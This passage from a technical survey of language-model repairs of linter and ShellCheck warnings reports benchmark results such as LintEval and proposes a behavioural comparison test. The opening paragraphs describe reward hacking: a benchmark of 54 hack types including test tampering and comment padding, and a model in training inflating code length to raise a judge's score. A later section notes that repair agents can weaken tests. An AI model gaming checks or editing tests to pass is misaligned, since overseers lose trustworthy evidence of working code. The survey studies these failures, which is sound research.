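The benchmark includes quality measures as well as tests. Its 54 types of hack include padding code with comments, adding elaborate type annotations for show, and writing needlessly complicated solutions. Detectors identified tampering with tests much better than manipulation of style, which was among the types they recognised worst. They often dismissed poor code as ordinary bad engineering, or accepted a hack because the user in the session had approved the result. The sessions were synthetic, so they don't show how often such hacks arise in training.

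*The Verification Horizon* reports one case from training on a quality judgement. When a language model scored web pages from their code and screenshots, the model in training wrote longer and longer code to raise its score. Using a judge that operated each page in a browser avoided this. The quality checks in both studies differ from a linter's rules, and none of Deshpande and colleagues' 54 types covers silencing an analyser. A program can find suppression comments by searching the text, so adding cases like `cd "$dir" || exit` would be more useful, because detecting them requires working out what the script is for.

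## How often the repaired code still works

A good repair clears the warning without breaking anything that already worked. Few studies check both, partly because they define "fixed" differently.

### Four meanings of "fixed"

The easiest standard to meet is that the analyser no longer reports the warning. *Copilot Evaluation Harness* (2024), a set of tests for coding assistants, also requires that the file still parses and that no other error has appeared, but the broken repair `grep "$grep_opts"` would still pass.

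"Fixed" can also mean that the code passes its tests, but a pass is only as informative as the tests. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026), some generated patches passed all of a project's tests without implementing the fix, so two doctoral students inspected the patches by hand. Farrag (2026) found in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* that the code released with an earlier study defined the tests for one benchmark but never called them.

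A repair agent may edit the tests too. In one Java project, CodeCureAgent replaced the line ending `\n` with `%n`, which adapts to the operating system, and a test that imitated Windows then failed. The agent changed the test to accept either line ending. Joos and colleagues reasonably count this as a success because the test was faulty, but an agent that can edit tests could also weaken a good one.

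Reviewers can catch changes that the tests miss. They approved 45% of the CORE patches that passed the analyser's checks, and about 85% of BitsAI-Fix's repairs by the end of its pilot. But reviewers seldom run the code, and they may reject a working patch because it changes too much.

A final measure is whether developers keep the change. According to *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025), engineers at Meta merged 25.5% of the nearly 1,600 changes that a repair agent proposed over three months. The agent was repairing failed tests, not static analysis warnings, and some of the rejected changes may have worked.

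A change can be broken even if developers keep it. The quotes that disabled Bitcoin Core's signature check passed ShellCheck, and the project kept them for more than four years.

The table shows which of these four things the main studies measured.

| Study | Analyser silent | Tests pass | Reviewer approves | Developer keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues: BashCoder-R1, new scripts | Yes | Yes | Reasoning only | No |
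| SLMFix, Bash commands | Syntax errors only | No | No | No |
| PSSec, PowerShell scripts | Yes | No | 100 training examples | No |
| Li and colleagues: BitsAI-Fix, Go | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wadhwa and colleagues: CORE, Python | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Joos and colleagues: CodeCureAgent, Java | Yes | Yes | One researcher | No |
| Blyth and colleagues: feedback loop, Python | Yes | Yes | No | No |
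| Yao and colleagues: REAL, new Python programs | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Deng and colleagues: LintEval, three languages | Yes | Yes | No | No |

No study in the table measured all four. LintEval shows most clearly whether repaired code still works, because every program in it passes a large set of tests before the model edits it.

### LintEval

Deng and colleagues published LintEval in October 2026. They collected 13,061 correct solutions to programming-contest problems and ran clang-tidy on the C++ programs, Pylint on the Python and PMD on the Java. The linters issued 171,662 warnings, about two thirds of them concerning style. The average program has 61 lines and 13 warnings. Each problem comes with 50 to 200 tests.

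The model receives a program and its warnings. The prompt tells it to clear as many as possible, add no new ones, keep the edits small and preserve what the program does. It gets one attempt and can't run the tests. Deng and colleagues then calculate two main scores:

pass rate = programs that still pass all their tests / all programs

net reduction = (original warnings removed − new warnings added) / original warnings

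The net reduction covers only programs that still pass. Suppose a model edits three programs with ten warnings each. It clears nine warnings in the first but adds one, clears all ten in the second, and breaks the third. The pass rate is 67%, and the net reduction is (8 + 10) / 20, or 90%, because the calculation leaves out the broken program's warnings.

| System | Pass rate | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|
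| No change | 100% | 0% |
| Rule-based fixers | 76.3% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.3% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 65.3% | 61.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57.6% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 53.0% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 48.8% | −1.2% |

GPT-5.4-mini broke almost a third of the programs it was given, but it removed nine tenths of the warnings in the programs that still worked. The smallest model broke half of the programs and, in the rest, added slightly more warnings than it removed.

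These scores apparently come from a sample of 498 programs in the benchmark, because the pass rates for each language correspond to whole numbers of programs out of 244 in C++, 203 in Python and 51 in Java. GPT-5.4-mini's 68.3% would then be 340 programs, with a margin of error of about four percentage points.

Deng and colleagues also found that GPT-5.4-mini achieved a net reduction in warnings of 89.2% in its broken programs, almost the same as in its working ones. A reward based on the number of warnings would therefore have scored both groups about equally. The linter was more informative about weak models. Warnings rose by 88% in the programs that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B broke, so rejecting any program with more warnings than before would have caught some of its failures.

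### What changed the pass rate

Hiding the warnings had the largest effect. When GPT-5.4-mini received only the program and the instruction to improve it, its pass rate rose from 68.3% to 95.4% and its net reduction fell from 90.4% to 45.4%. The other three models' pass rates in this experiment rose by 5 to 12 points.

The amount of editing doesn't explain GPT-5.4-mini's result, although Deng and colleagues plausibly suggest that a list of warnings pressures a model to modify working code. In the programs that still passed, GPT-5.4-mini changed an average of 69 lines without the list and 60 with it, so it could rewrite programs extensively without breaking them. It still removed about 92% of the original warnings, but its net reduction fell because it added new ones, equal to almost half the original number. The damage seems to have come from its attempts to satisfy particular rules.

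Whether to show the model the warnings depends on whether a team has tests. With tests, the team can keep each revision that passes and restore the original program otherwise. If broken and working programs start with equally many warnings, showing the list then removes about 62% of all warnings (0.683 × 0.904), and hiding it removes about 43%. Without tests, the team can't tell which programs to restore, and showing the list removes more warnings but causes more than six times as many failures as hiding it.

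Programs with more warnings were also more likely to break. GPT-5.4-mini's pass rate was 82.1% on programs with one warning, 75.1% with two to five, 60.0% with six to ten and 63.9% with more than ten. The 82.1% is probably based on only 39 programs, seven of which the model broke.

This doesn't show that repairing one warning at a time is safer. If each of ten separate repairs had an 18% chance of breaking the program, and nothing caught the failures along the way, only about 14% of programs would still work after all ten. Repairing one warning at a time helps when the program is tested after each repair.

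Deng and colleagues ran a simple coding agent on the same LintEval programs for three rounds, but the additional linter feedback did not undo the damage.

| Model | Pass rate, round 1 → 3 | Net reduction, round 1 → 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.5% → 65.9% | 77.9% → 86.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67.1% → 63.3% | 71.3% → 81.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.4% → 55.2% | 18.7% → 20.6% |

Each drop in pass rate is small and could be due to chance, but the rate fell for all three models. Another round of repair gives the model another opportunity to clear warnings, but the linter doesn't detect when a change makes the program print the wrong answer.

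### Training on worked repairs

Deng and colleagues also fine-tuned small models on 1,196 examples from problems outside the benchmark. Each example contained a program, its warnings and a cleaned version that GPT-5.2 had written. They checked a tenth of the examples by hand to confirm that the cleaned program still behaved like the original.

The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model learned to remove warnings but produced working code less often. Its net reduction in warnings rose from −1.2% to 79.9%, while its pass rate fell from 48.8% to 37.8%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, net reduction rose from 24.7% to 76.0% and the pass rate rose from 53.0% to 61.2%.

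The larger model's pass rate rose by 23.6 points on Python programs but fell by about two points on both C++ and Java. Before training, the model had done worst on Python, with only 35.5% of programs still working, so training may mostly have corrected a weakness in that language.

Another version of the 7-billion-parameter model was trained only to write contest solutions from problem descriptions, with no warnings or repairs in its training data. It had the higher pass rate, 68.3%, but a net reduction of only 15.8%. It changed about 12 lines per working program, compared with 50 for the version trained on repairs. A high pass rate can mean that the model left most of the code alone.

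### How the programs broke

Most of GPT-5.4-mini's broken programs still compiled and ran. The appendix to LintEval sorts a set of failed revisions by type, and the percentages for this model are consistent with a set of only 57 revisions.

| Type of failure | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 82.5% | 49.5% |
| Does not build | 10.5% | 40.8% |
| Stops with an error | 5.3% | 9.7% |
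| Too slow | 1.8% | 0% |

A compile check, such as the one in BitsAI-Fix's reward, would have caught about a tenth of the stronger model's failures. For shell scripts, `bash -n` is a similar check and would also miss faults in code that still parses.

Running the program should easily catch many of the wrong answers. Only 19.1% of GPT-5.4-mini's wrong-answer programs passed at least nine tenths of their tests. The others failed more than one test in ten, so 20 randomly chosen tests would have at least an 88% chance of catching each one. A small test suite may therefore provide much of the benefit of a large one, provided it covers varied inputs.

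In one C++ example, the linter warned that dividing two integers discards the fraction. The model changed the type of the variable that stored the result, but this didn't help because the integer division had already discarded the fraction. In a Python example, the model rewrote a 15-line function as 42 lines to remove one unused variable. The new code passed the tests but triggered three new warnings.

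The rule-based fixers also broke 23.7% of the programs, and Deng and colleagues don't explain how. Clang-tidy's automatic fixes removed 77.0% of the C++ warnings, those of the linter Ruff removed 36.8% of the Python warnings, and google-java-format removed 5.2% of the Java warnings. The Java tool only changes the layout of the code, which should rarely affect what a program does. Most of the damage probably came from the many edits to C++ programs, perhaps because separate fixes to the same lines conflicted.

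A fixed rule can also be wrong for a particular program. Joos and colleagues tested Sorald, a rule-based tool that repairs certain SonarQube warnings in Java. Of the 62 warnings it could handle, six were false positives where following the rule would have broken the code. Sorald produced 55 patches, only 43 of which passed the build, the analyser and the tests. ShellCheck's automatic fix for `grep $grep_opts` also breaks the code.

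### How far the results carry over

LintEval consists of short, self-contained contest programs and includes no shell scripts. The programs read some input and print an answer, so they are much easier to test than production code spread over many files. The failure rate is more worrying in one respect, because the models were given the whole program. But contest code also has unusually many style warnings, such as those about one-letter variable names, and a team that asked for only a few important repairs might break fewer programs.

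Newer models have overtaken all of those in the table, so the 68.3% pass rate is a poor estimate for today's best. Farrag's November 2026 experiment gives some idea of how newer small models behave. Six models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewed short Python and Java programs and proposed a fix for any they judged faulty. Of 406 fixes to programs that were already correct, 17.5% failed the tests or did not run. The models looked for faults without a linter, so this figure can't be compared directly with LintEval's, but it suggests that newer models can still break correct code when they try to fix a false positive.

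The same models did better on real faults. When they correctly rejected a faulty program, 93.1% of their fixes passed the tests. On the programs with the strictest test suites, 85.1% passed.

### No measurement for ShellCheck repairs

No published study appears to measure how often repairs guided by ShellCheck preserve a script's behaviour. *Announcing shellcheck-gpt* gives a demonstration but no success rate. Yu and colleagues ran functional tests on new scripts rather than repaired ones, and some scripts passed even though they did not parse. The nearest result is for PowerShell, where the PSSec researchers read a sample of the repairs without running them.

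Existing work provides some of what is needed to test whether repaired code still works. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reference-less Automatic Code Validation and Refinement* (2025) uses 150 Bash tasks with tests that run the code, but the model writes each command from a description. *InterCode* (2023), a benchmark for models that work interactively, compares the file system changes made by a model's Bash commands with those made by a reference solution. Its test folders include files with special characters in their names.

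### A comparison test for shell repairs

A suitable test would run the original and repaired scripts from identical starting conditions and compare what they do. On inputs that the original handles correctly, its result can be used as the expected result, which avoids much of the work of writing shell tests.

Each run needs its own disposable container, with the same files, settings and clock and no network access. The container can include real copies of ordinary tools such as `grep`, but commands that restart services or contact other machines need dummy versions that record their arguments and return a chosen exit code. The recorded arguments are particularly useful for detecting quoting faults, which often change how many arguments a command receives.

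The inputs should include ordinary ones and some that trigger the fault each rule describes:

| Condition | What can go wrong | Rules it tests |
|---|---|---|
| File name with a space | One name becomes two arguments | SC2086, SC2046, SC2068 |
| Empty variable | A path points to the root directory, or an argument disappears | SC2115, SC2086 |
| Value containing `*`, `?` or `[` | The shell replaces it with matching file names | SC2086, SC2046 |
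| Failing command, such as `cd` to a missing directory | The script carries on in the wrong place | SC2164 |
| Input line with a backslash | `read` alters the text | SC2162 |

After each run, the test program records the output, error messages and exit code, and every file that the script created, changed or deleted. It should run the original script twice, so that anything that differs between those two runs, such as a time or a random file name, isn't counted against the repair. It should also ignore line numbers in error messages, because a patch that adds a line will change them.

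Some differences are the purpose of the repair. When the user names `my report.txt`, for example, a script that runs `rm $file` should delete something different after the repair. Requiring identical behaviour on that input would reject the repair. The right interpretation depends on whether the original script worked:

| Original script | Repaired script does the same | Repaired script does something different |
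|---|---|---|
| Worked on this input | Behaviour preserved | Probably broken |
| Failed as the warning describes | Fault not repaired | Compare with the intended result |

For `grep $grep_opts`, the input with two options falls in the first row. The array repair gives the same output as the original, while the quoted version stops with an error, so the test distinguishes two patches that ShellCheck treats alike. For the directory-cleaning loop, a missing directory falls in the second row. `cd "$dir" || true` behaves like the original and therefore fails. `|| continue` and `|| exit` both behave differently from the original, and someone has to say which result the script's users want.

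Deciding what behavior is intended takes the most effort in this test. The test template for each rule can include a default answer, such as that the script must treat a file name as a single argument. Whoever decides should do so before seeing the patches, because a plausible patch may influence their decision.

A language model could help judge differences in behavior that no written expected result covers. *Testora* (2025), a tool that checks proposed changes to Python projects, runs the old and new code and has a model answer five questions about each difference. It reports only differences that are noteworthy, repeatable, reachable through the public interface, produced by legal inputs, and contrary to the developer's intent. The limit to legal inputs matters for shell scripts too. In the Tor Project's script, a branch name with a space would expose word splitting, but Git doesn't allow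 such names, so the test should leave them out.

*Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles* (2026) uses fixed rules to settle the clear cases and a model to judge only the rest. This would suit shell repairs, since a deleted file or changed exit code on an ordinary input needs no interpretation.

There is little evidence on how well a model sorts such differences. *DiffTestGen* (2026) applied Testora's classifier to 70 proposed changes that altered a program's behaviour. The classifier flagged seven as possible faults, and manual inspection confirmed five. The researchers did not report inspecting the other 63, so the number of faults it missed is unknown. Most of the proposed changes were meant to alter behaviour, whereas most lint repairs should not alter it on ordinary inputs, so an unexplained difference after a lint repair deserves more suspicion.

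The results should include the share of repairs that preserve behaviour where the original script worked, the share that correct the fault where it didn't, and the share that do both. Leaving every script unchanged would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second. ShellCheck's own fixes would provide a more demanding baseline. If about 70% of repairs did both, a random sample of about 320 scripts would estimate that share to within five percentage points. The sample should include enough scripts with intentional word splitting to report their results separately, because otherwise a model that always adds quotes could score well.
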